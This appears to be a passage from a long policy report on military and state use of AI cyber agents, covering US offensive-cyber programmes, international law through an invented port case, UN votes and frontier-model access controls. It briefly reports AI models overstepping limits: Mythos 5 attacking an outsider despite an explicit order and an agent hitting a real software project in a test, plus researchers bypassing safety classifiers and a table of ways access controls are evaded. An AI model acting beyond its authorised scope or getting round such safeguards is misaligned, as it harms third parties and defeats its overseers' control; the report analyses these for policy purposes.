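US policy favours wider use of AI cyber agents. Just Security quotes the national cyber strategy as promising to adopt them in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption". The Pentagon has been preparing its own cyber strategy. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 2 September, in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*, that officials had previewed the strategy, which stressed offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December.

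The new Autonomous Warfare Command seems likely to change little in cyberspace. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by October 2027. Its approved mission covers drones and other unmanned systems and does not mention cyber operations.

### Private companies against foreign criminals

In August 2026 President Trump allowed approved US companies to break into foreign networks on the government's behalf. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) places this programme under the Justice and Homeland Security departments, not the Pentagon. The companies may act only against foreign criminal groups, whose systems they may spy on, disrupt or destroy.

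Two directors, one from each department, must review every operation and approve it in writing. They may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. A company that finds it has exceeded its approval, for example by hitting a computer in the United States, must stop and report it immediately.

The memorandum forbids attacks only on groups that are part of a foreign government or operate wholly under its direction, and groups count as neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. CSIS describes the ban more broadly, as covering groups associated with a state. Under the memorandum's text, a gang that a government merely protects or sometimes pays could be a legitimate target, although that government might treat the operation as an attack on its own people. CSIS notes that such ties are common in Russia and that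 working them out can take months.

Companies carry much of the legal risk of these operations, even though the government directs them. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, points out in *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) that the memorandum creates no new legal authority. Companies are protected only while they follow the government's directions exactly, and the US government cannot protect them from foreign courts. In a later commentary, *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Bailey argues that large companies are unlikely to accept such poorly defined risks.

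The departments may require each company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its contract. The memorandum does not say that any of this money would go to a victim, and it gives nobody a new right to sue the US government.

The memorandum has no specific rules for AI agents. If a company is protected only when it uses no discretion of its own, it could lose that protection when an agent improvises a route. The duty to stop begins only when the company discovers the problem, so a company that watches its agents closely would have to stop sooner than one that does not.

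The directors had until 11 October to write detailed procedures. Four days after the deadline, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the government was still recruiting leaders for the programme and had not settled how it would pay or protect the companies.

### China, Russia, Israel, the UK and NATO

The US publishes budgets, tenders and officials' speeches that reveal some of its plans for cyber agents. China and Russia publish much less, so the longer list of American projects does not show that the US is ahead.

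China reorganised its military cyber units into a separate Cyberspace Force in 2024. The best public evidence of how Chinese state hackers control agents is still the 2025 espionage campaign, in which people chose the targets and approved moving to a break-in but left most steps to Claude. That was an intelligence operation, so it may not reflect the rules for a wartime attack. Russia's defence ministry published principles for its forces' activities in the "information space" in 2011, before today's agents existed. NotPetya's spread in 2017 suggests that such principles did little to limit spillover.

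Israel says that a person must approve every air strike, but this does not show what approval its cyber units require. Britain's National Cyber Force says its operations are accountable, precise and calibrated, and subject to ministers' approval and outside oversight. These commitments apply whatever tools the force uses, but they do not specify how many steps an AI agent may take between approvals.

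NATO itself has no offensive cyber force. Member states can volunteer to carry out operations for it, and each keeps control of its own people and tools. In a joint operation, one member's AI agents might therefore need approval for each break-in, while another's act on their own within preset limits. A NATO commander would need to know these differences before relying on either member's agents.

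### Which safeguards have been tested

A senior official usually approves cyber operations that people carry out. This makes someone take responsibility, but there is no public test of whether it keeps an AI agent within its limits. An official who approves a target may know nothing about the networks the agent will cross to reach it. The approval would be more useful if it listed the networks the agent may enter and expired as soon as the agent needed to enter one not on the list.

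A written risk assessment could require planners to describe those networks and the likely side effects. Its value depends on who writes it and how well they have tested the agent. AISI's specialists did not foresee what Mythos 5 would do in July. The Pentagon may also lack the staff for such assessments. Bot Mutiny reports that the Pentagon's AI office told government auditors it had filled only 3 of the 10 positions on its responsible AI team.

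Stuxnet is a precedent for time and target limits. Its makers programmed it to damage only one arrangement of machinery and to stop spreading on 24 June 2012. It still reached about 100,000 computers, but the only known physical damage was at the Iranian uranium plant, so the target limit controlled the damage much better than the spread.

Stuxnet's limits were fixed in code that the program could not reinterpret. A written instruction to a language model is a weaker limit. In replays of the July incident, Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite an explicit order not to. An armed force could put an ordinary program between the model and the network to block connections to any address not on an approved list. But if that program travels with the agent into an enemy network, the enemy may be able to change it.

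During the WannaCry outbreak of 2017, a security researcher accidentally tested remote shutdown when he registered a web address he had found in the program's code. Only copies that could reach the address stopped spreading. Similarly, an order to stop could not reach an ECHOTRIBBLE agent in a disconnected network.

A safer design would make the agent stop unless it received new permission by a set time. The agent would then stop even if it lost contact, but a broken link would also end some missions, and an enemy who found the agent could stop it by blocking its messages. The Army has asked for a master switch for Project Griffin's defensive agents, which work on networks the Army controls. Neither kind of shutdown has been publicly tested on an AI agent that copies itself through someone else's network.

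## International law and agreements between states

An armed force can loosen its own orders at any time, but doing so doesn't change its legal duties to other states. Governments broadly agree that existing international law applies in cyberspace, but they disagree about what several of its rules mean there. They have no binding international rules specifically for military AI.

### Is it lawful to shut down a port?

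Suppose two invented neighbours, Norland and Estmark, are in a dispute. Norland's army wants an AI agent to shut down the booking system of Estmark's main port for three days. The system schedules 1,000 lorries a day, 40 of them for Estmark's army. No equipment would break, but the port's staff would have to reinstall the software.

Norland's legal adviser has to ask whether the operation breaches Estmark's sovereignty, whether it is a use of force, whether there is an armed conflict, whether the shutdown is an "attack", and whether it would meet the rules that apply to attacks. Three disputes affect the answers:

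| Disputed point | Yes | No | What it decides at the port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is sovereignty a rule in itself? | France, Germany, the Netherlands, Canada | Britain | Whether the break-in alone can be unlawful |
| Does loss of function count as damage? | France, Germany, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) | Israel | Whether the shutdown is an attack |
| Is data a protected object? | France, Norway | Israel, Denmark | Whether Norland may delete civilian bookings |

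Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory, including the computers there. Britain has said since 2018 that sovereignty is a principle behind other rules, and that a cyber operation is unlawful only if it breaks one of those rules, such as the ban on coercing another state in its own affairs. US defence lawyers have expressed some sympathy for this view. The British position gives a government more freedom to disrupt a criminal's server abroad, but it leaves victims without a legal complaint when an intrusion does harm without coercing anyone. Countries that treat sovereignty as a rule in itself disagree about how serious an intrusion must be to breach it. France says that entering its systems can be enough on its own, while Canada disregards negligible effects. A three-day shutdown would probably be a breach by either standard.

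The UN Charter bans the use of force between states. Most governments decide whether a cyber operation counts as force by comparing its scale and effects with those of a physical one. If the agent made a crane drop a container on the dockers, few lawyers would hesitate to call it force, but a shutdown that breaks nothing and hurts nobody would probably not qualify. France and the Netherlands have not ruled out that very serious economic harm could be enough.

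International humanitarian law, which restricts how parties fight and protects civilians, applies only once an armed conflict exists. An armed conflict between states begins when they use armed force against each other. If Norland and Estmark are already exchanging missiles, this law also covers the port operation. If the shutdown is the only hostile act, it is doubtful that an armed conflict exists. Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), an article by the Dutch military law scholars Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, assumes that the vast majority of offensive cyber operations take place in peacetime.

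### What counts as an attack in war

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that governs wars between states, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Lawyers understand this to mean acts expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. The US and Israel have not joined the treaty, but they accept many of its rules as customary international law.

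The port case depends on whether a system that has stopped working counts as damaged. Israel says that loss of function alone is not enough. France counts even a temporary loss if the victim has to act to restore the system. The *Tallinn Manual*, the best-known study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts were divided. Most would count a loss of function if the repair required replacing a physical part, and some would also count having to reinstall the operating system. The port's staff would need to reinstall software, so these experts might disagree about the case.

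Suppose instead that the agent leaves the system running and deletes civilian bookings. Israel holds that only tangible things are objects, and most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts agreed. On that view, deleting the bookings is not an attack unless it leads to injury or physical damage. The legal scholar Kubo Mačák argues that the meaning of "object" can develop with technology, and France treats content such as bank and medical records as protected. The case for protecting data is stronger in practice, because losing a country's land or pension records could harm civilians far more than losing a warehouse. The case against rests on the ordinary meaning of "object", the word governments agreed to in 1977.

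Pouw and Pijpers imagine two allies who use the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. The malware disables military systems, and its effects spread to civilian ones. One ally considers this an attack and must follow all the rules on attacks. The other considers it an ordinary military operation, with only a general duty of constant care towards civilians and any other rules that apply below the threshold of an attack. Lawyers also dispute what those other rules are. Pouw and Pijpers warn that states may design operations to stay just under the threshold.

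### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

If the shutdown is an attack, the principle of distinction requires Norland to direct it at a military objective. A civilian system becomes a military objective if its use contributes effectively to military action and disabling it offers a definite military advantage. The law sets no minimum share of military use, so 40 lorries in 1,000 could be enough. But if Estmark's army could send its lorries through another port, disabling the system might offer no definite advantage.

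Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Only deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects count as harm. The foreseeable death of a patient whose medicine is stuck at the port therefore counts, but a late delivery of furniture does not. If loss of function counts as damage, Norland must also consider any other civilian systems that would stop working.

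The case could depend on the duty to take precautions, which requires Norland to do everything feasible to check the target and to choose methods that spare civilians. If the agent could delay only the army's 40 lorries, with much the same military result, Norland could not lawfully shut down the whole system. A state with a more capable agent may therefore have a legal duty to be more selective, because the agent makes a more selective operation feasible.

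### What changes when an agent carries out the operation

Pouw and Pijpers caution against blaming AI for problems that come from vague legal terms or from cyberspace itself. They are largely right, since everything said about the port so far would also apply to a human hacker. But an agent that chooses its own method can change an operation's legal category after the adviser has approved it. If the adviser approves a brief interruption and the agent instead wipes the servers, a lawful disruption may have become an unlawful attack.

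Commanders must also judge proportionality before an attack, from the harm they expect. Suppose tests show that the agent strays from the port's network in 1 run in 50, and that 1 in 10 of those runs disables a hospital. Each operation then has a 0.2 per cent chance of disabling a hospital, which a commander might accept for an important target. Because commanders normally assess each attack separately, an armed force could judge each of 500 such operations proportionate, even though it should expect them to disable one hospital in total.

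Commanders must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. An agent out of contact with its operators would have to make that judgement itself.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to check whether using a new weapon would break international law. It does not prescribe a method, and governments usually keep the results secret. Engineers can test a sample of missiles and expect the rest to behave similarly, but an AI agent may behave differently in every network. If its behaviour depended on only 20 yes-or-no features of a network, there would be about a million combinations (2²⁰), and 1,000 tests would cover about 0.1 per cent of them. Reviewers could limit the problem by approving an agent only with a particular model, a list of permitted networks and a fixed set of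 tools, and by repeating the review whenever any of these changes.

### When a state answers for an agent

If the agent does something it was not ordered to do, Norland can't escape responsibility by blaming the software. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for what its armed forces and agencies do, even when they exceed their orders. The law does not treat an AI agent as a separate person, so the agent is most likely a tool of whoever runs it. The attack on a real software project during AISI's July 2026 test was therefore probably an act of the British state, although nobody had ordered it. Even so, the attack may not have broken a rule between states, because it failed.

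Private operators are harder to connect to a government, because Estmark would usually have to show that Norland instructed, directed or controlled the company or hacking group in that particular operation. Csernatoni and Pawlak write that states remain responsible for the operations they deploy, but autonomous agents could make responsibility much harder to prove. Some rules, such as the ban on coercive intervention, arguably also require intent, which is hard to show if the agent may have gone beyond its instructions.

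### Civilians who launch agents

Civilians sometimes join a war from their own computers. Two days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister called for volunteers to join what became the IT Army of Ukraine. Its Telegram channel reached about 300,000 subscribers within weeks. Administrators posted targets there, and volunteers flooded them with traffic.

Civilians lose their protection from direct attack for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an act counts as direct participation if it is likely to cause enough harm, is meant to support one side against the other, and directly causes the harm. An act meets the last condition if it causes the harm in one step or is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does. Planting a mine and guiding a drone to its target for someone else to fire both qualify. Paying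 for weapons or assembling bomb parts does not, even if the attack could not happen without it.

Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, argue that the direct causation test fails when a civilian gives an AI agent a goal, launches it and walks away. The agent then spends hours or days choosing vulnerabilities and writing exploits, so the harm is many steps from the launch. Nor is the launch part of a coordinated operation, because no other person takes part and nobody planned the details in advance. The civilian's contribution therefore counts as indirect, like weapons research, and the civilian keeps their protection from attack. A civilian who approves each of the agent's steps could lose that protection. Saito and colleagues consider this result contrary to the rule's purpose, since both civilians meant to harm a military target.

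They propose recording how much the person decided before launch, on a scale of five levels. Applied to the invented port, it would look like this:

| Level | What the person decides | Instruction to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target, method and steps | "Run this exploit against the booking server at 6 a.m." |
| 2 | Target and type of method | "Get into the booking server with a stolen password and stop it" |
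| 3 | Target | "Stop the booking server" |
| 4 | A group of possible targets | "Disrupt army deliveries at the port" |
| 5 | Only the aim | "Slow down supplies to Estmark's army" |

The existing test works well at levels 1 and 2 and becomes harder to apply at levels 3 and 4. Saito and colleagues conclude that it no longer works at level 5. They place their own example at level 5, but it seems closer to level 4, because the volunteer chooses a particular military logistics company and leaves the agent to find its weak points.

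Mines are another difficulty for the argument, since nobody acts between planting one and the explosion. The paper's answer is that whoever plants a mine has already decided what it will do, whereas an agent makes new decisions after launch. This difference is real but may matter less if the volunteer chose the victim and the agent chose only the route. A court could reasonably treat launching the agent in that case as direct participation.

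A volunteer would be unwise to rely on the loophole. The ICRC's guidance does not bind states, and an enemy commander may apply a broader test of direct participation. Even a civilian who stays protected from attack can be prosecuted for hacking. If launching an agent does count as direct participation, it is unclear whether the volunteer loses protection for the few minutes the launch takes or for the days the agent runs.

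Companies that host agents could log the level of each instruction, but volunteers who run agents on their own computers would leave no such record. Someone could also split a vague goal into several requests that look precise. The ICRC's eight rules for civilian hackers, published in 2023, are simpler. One is not to use tools that spread automatically and damage military and civilian objects indiscriminately.

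### Espionage and propaganda

International law has no general ban on peacetime espionage. Countries punish foreign spies under their own criminal law but also spy themselves. A country that shares France's view of sovereignty can call a break-in unlawful, but on the British view, copying data would usually break no international rule. An intruder can therefore prepare for sabotage for years without doing anything clearly unlawful, as Volt Typhoon's long presence in US infrastructure shows. In war, spying on a network normally does not count as an attack because it damages nothing.

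International law also has few rules on propaganda. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires its members to prohibit propaganda for war by law, and inciting genocide is an international crime. A state may not coerce another in matters such as its choice of government, so changing the vote count would be unlawful. Trying to persuade voters, even with lies and fake accounts, usually is not coercion. In wartime, an army may deceive the enemy, but it may not threaten violence mainly to terrorise civilians. Most of the fake news sites and invented accounts that AI companies found in 2026 would therefore break company rules, and perhaps national laws, without clearly breaking international law.

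### The UN norms of 2015

In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the US, China and Russia, agreed on 11 norms for how states should behave in cyberspace in peacetime. The UN General Assembly called on all members to follow them. Under the norms, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, harm its emergency cyber response teams, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful operations. They should also help other states that come under attack and encourage people to report vulnerabilities.

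The norms are voluntary, and they have not prevented serious breaches. Hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in the same month that the Assembly endorsed the norms, and Russia released NotPetya less than two years later. Governments can still use the norms to explain publicly why they object to an operation. Several norms cover only what a state does "intentionally" or "knowingly", which is a weakness when states use AI agents. A state whose agent shut down a hospital by mistake could say that it had not done so intentionally or knowingly.

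A UN working group open to all member states agreed in July 2025 to create a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which took over its talks on cybersecurity in 2026. The new body works by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule. Russia has long argued for a binding treaty, but members have not agreed whether one is needed or the existing norms are enough.

### UN votes on military AI

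The UN General Assembly has dealt with military AI separately from cyber operations. In December 2024 it adopted its first resolution on military AI, led by Korea and the Netherlands. The *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) affirms that international law applies throughout the technology's life cycle. The resolution also encourages states to address the risks of military AI, including arms races and miscalculation, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

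Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* records that Mexico proposed a separate resolution on AI in nuclear command in 2025. The Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command and communication systems, including any that use AI, until all nuclear weapons are gone. The table gives votes in the First Committee, where all members consider disarmament before the Assembly votes. It also includes a 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, with figures from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

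| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 |
| Military AI, 2025 | 166 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

Only Russia and North Korea voted against the UN resolution on military AI in 2024. In 2025 the US joined the opponents, and both the US and Russia also voted against a resolution on AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full General Assembly later adopted the military AI resolution by 167 votes to 5 and the nuclear resolution by 118 to 9, the United Nations reports. Britain, France, Israel and North Korea also voted against the nuclear resolution.

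States that voted against that text may still oppose letting AI launch missiles. The US, Britain and France had jointly promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They may have objected to wording that covers whole command systems or refers to eliminating their arsenals.

Support for the broader resolution grew in 2026. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the committee approved a third version on 30 October with 171 votes in favour. This version provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use.

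UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI are not legally binding, and even states that vote for them may reject parts of them. India voted for the 2025 resolution but abstained on two paragraphs. *India's Explanations of Vote* (Government of India, 2025) explains that India does not accept human rights law obligations in armed conflict, including when armed forces use AI.

Separate talks in Geneva cover autonomous weapons. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the two countries looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules before a November 2026 conference there. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) reported that the participating countries agreed only to keep talking and left open whether any future rules would bind them. Even a treaty might not have covered the port, because the Geneva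 talks are mainly about weapons that select and physically strike people or objects.

### REAIM, the Paris Call and Guterres

Korea and the Netherlands started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which have produced non-binding texts. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 governments, including the US and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use. In Seoul in 2024, 61 countries supported a more detailed plan that included human control over nuclear weapons, but China did not support it. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document. The US and China, the two countries whose military AI matters most, were not among them.

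Six countries, among them France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could still be useful, for example if one signatory's AI agent strays into another's network.

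Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He cannot require any government to join such a framework.

In October 2026 the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, announced a more modest initiative, a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers. It is also drafting voluntary guidelines for industry. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that the US, Russia, China, Britain and France have funded the centre that runs the forum. Some of these governments voted against the UN resolutions, so they seem more willing to fund discussion than to accept even non-binding demands.

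### The military exclusion in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but it does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army and a hospital use the same model, the Act can still apply to the hospital's use. Csernatoni and Pawlak point out that some of the most important autonomous cyber tools may appear in the area the Act excludes. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI also excludes national defence. European armed forces remain subject to international humanitarian law and their own countries' rules, but the Act does not require them to test or register a cyber agent.

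### Can anyone check a red line?

Csernatoni and Pawlak want the EU to push for red lines against autonomous operations that target hospitals, other critical civilian infrastructure or nuclear command systems. A government is more likely to accept such limits if it can check whether its rivals follow them.

Older arms control agreements relied on physical measurements. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missile but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried more warheads, so inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that AI has no comparable test. Researchers can't yet examine a model's inner workings well enough to prove to other experts what it will do.

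Even a perfect test of one model would not be enough to verify an agreement. An inspector could confirm that a file is identical to an approved one, but its owner could keep another copy elsewhere or change its instructions minutes later. Many of the tools used to defend a network can also be used to attack one. An inspection could also reveal which vulnerabilities an agent exploits.

A government gains from secretly breaking an agreement if

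G > p × L

where G is the advantage it expects, p is the chance that others find out and L is what it would lose if they did. If L is 20 times G, the agreement deters cheating only when the chance of discovery is above 5 per cent. Inspectors might exceed that for missile factories, but could easily fall short for software that fits on a few disks.

An agreement has better prospects if it covers what states do instead of what software they own. Hospital staff can tell when their systems stop working, and outside experts can examine the systems afterwards. Hospitals already have special protection in war, so a red line against attacking them would mainly need to extend a clear rule to peacetime and to AI agents that act by mistake. The ICRC is developing a digital version of the red cross emblem that software could recognise in a network. An AI agent could check for the emblem before acting,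 but it would also help criminals find hospitals, and an army could misuse it to hide a military server.

Nuclear command systems are much harder to protect this way, because governments won't give rivals a list of secret networks to avoid. A government that found an intruder in one might say nothing, to avoid revealing a weakness. Each side would have to trust that the other's agents were staying out, although even without inspections, the fear of a mistaken nuclear alert gives both sides a reason to keep their agents away.

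Fujimoto and Benz suggest that governments could start with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons. One such measure is the directory the UN has kept since 2024, which lists officials whom governments can contact when they discover a cyberattack. If Norland's agent strayed into a hospital's network, Norland could use the directory to warn Estmark and explain how to stop the agent.

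## Who may use the most capable models

States can't easily inspect each other's AI agents, but a few companies control the models behind the best ones. These companies and their governments can decide who uses a model, and in 2026 they did so several times.

### Weights, services, computing power, accounts and payments

A model's weights are the numbers it learnt in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without its maker's permission. Most leading American AI companies therefore keep their weights on guarded servers and sell access over the internet, which lets them refuse a user at several points.

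| Point of control | Who controls it | How people evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, until it publishes them | Stealing them, or using another maker's open-weight model |
| Service | The developer or a cloud company | Disguising a harmful task as a harmless one |
| Computing power | Chip makers, cloud companies and governments that license exports | Smuggling chips, renting machines abroad or using smaller models |
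| Accounts | Whoever sells access | Using stolen, borrowed or resold accounts |
| Payments | Banks, card companies and the seller | Paying through an intermediary |

Controls on the service are the easiest to adjust, because the company can see requests, block some of them and ban users. A developer that has published a model's weights can do none of this and cannot take the weights back.

Limits on computing power restrict training much more than use. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and the US has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Running a finished open-weight model for a small group of hackers may take only one rented server. Payment checks can also miss small attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest simulated break-in cost about $50, and a payment that small is unlikely to attract a bank's attention. These checks are more useful against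 someone who buys enough computing to run thousands of agents.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. The model had found thousands of zero-days, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to less careful developers, and wanted defenders to have them first. Through Project Glasswing it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million of free use.

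In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It selected organisations whose code many others depend on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

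When it announced this expansion on 2 June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released a more capable model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and, with different safeguards, to selected defenders as Claude Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

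Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers and select which requests to pass on. This is difficult because a programmer who wants to repair a flaw may ask the same question as a criminal who wants to exploit it. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. With this setting, a user who got past them would usually get an answer of little use in an attack.

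### The US directive of 12 June

Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reported. The ban applied inside the United States too, even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the directive gave no details of the security concern. It argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that such a standard would stop nearly all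 new releases. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same flaws and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also find them. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reportedly write the code. If so, switching off Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers. However, Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government had to decide before anyone knew how far the bypass went. The ban on foreigners was also poorly suited to the problem, because an American criminal could have used the same bypass.

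The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to a department letter reported by Fortune, and Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

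Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others also began drafting a scale to rate how severe a bypass is. It would cover how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same.

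### Version 5.2 and the three tiers

On 9 November Anthropic released version 5.2 in the same two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. The 55 per cent figure alone can't confirm this, because a classifier that blocks fewer requests may be raising fewer false alarms or missing more attacks.

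Since October, security workers have applied through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it adds | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, studying malicious software, confirming flaws | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Writing exploits and attacking networks with the owner's permission | Two weeks |
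| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | None |

Individuals must show a photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Firms paid to test networks by attacking them must provide evidence such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a security flaw. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier with the US government. All three tiers forbid uses such as extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data.

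OpenAI also separates ordinary users from vetted ones. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company planned to release its Astra model broadly but to limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The June directive came a few months after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over how the armed forces could use Claude. Anthropic's contract, worth up to $200 million, ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that new AI contracts allow any lawful use.

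Pentagon officials argued that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful military operation, especially in an emergency. They said they had no plans to let AI control weapons alone or to use it for mass surveillance of Americans, and that the law already forbade such surveillance. Anthropic replied that AI models were not reliable enough to control weapons alone. It also argued that the law had fallen behind, because US agencies can buy records of people's movements and browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these into a file on almost anyone.

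Both sides had good arguments. In a democracy, elected governments should set military policy, and a commander needs to know that a tool will work when needed. But later tests supported Anthropic's doubts about reliability, since Claude Mythos 5 sometimes attacked an outsider despite an explicit order not to. The experiments on naming anonymous accounts also showed that AI can cheaply assemble a file on someone from scattered facts.

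Anthropic refused to drop the two limits by Hegseth's deadline of 27 February. That day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California suspended the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Anthropic therefore remained shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies. By June it was promising the government early access to its models.

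### States that depend on foreign models

A state that relies on a foreign model can lose it in two ways. The supplier may object to how the state uses the model, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. Or the supplier's government may cut off access, as the US did in June with a directive that did not distinguish between allies and rivals. If a European ministry had built its network defence on Fable 5, it would have lost the model late on a Friday night and waited 18 days to get it back.

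The ministry could have switched to an older Claude model, since the directive did not restrict those. A contract with a second American company would protect it less reliably, because Washington could restrict both suppliers at once. The ministry would also have to retest its agents on the replacement, since models differ in how well they stay within limits.

An open-weight model running on the ministry's own computers is safe from being switched off. But it would probably be less capable and, judging by Google DeepMind's November tests, much easier to hijack. It might be sensible to use a leading foreign model for difficult work, such as finding flaws, and a local one for services that must not stop. Staff would need to practise running those services on the local model before they had to.

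### The request to pause cryptography research

Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and military orders by relying on mathematical problems too hard to solve in practice. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research.

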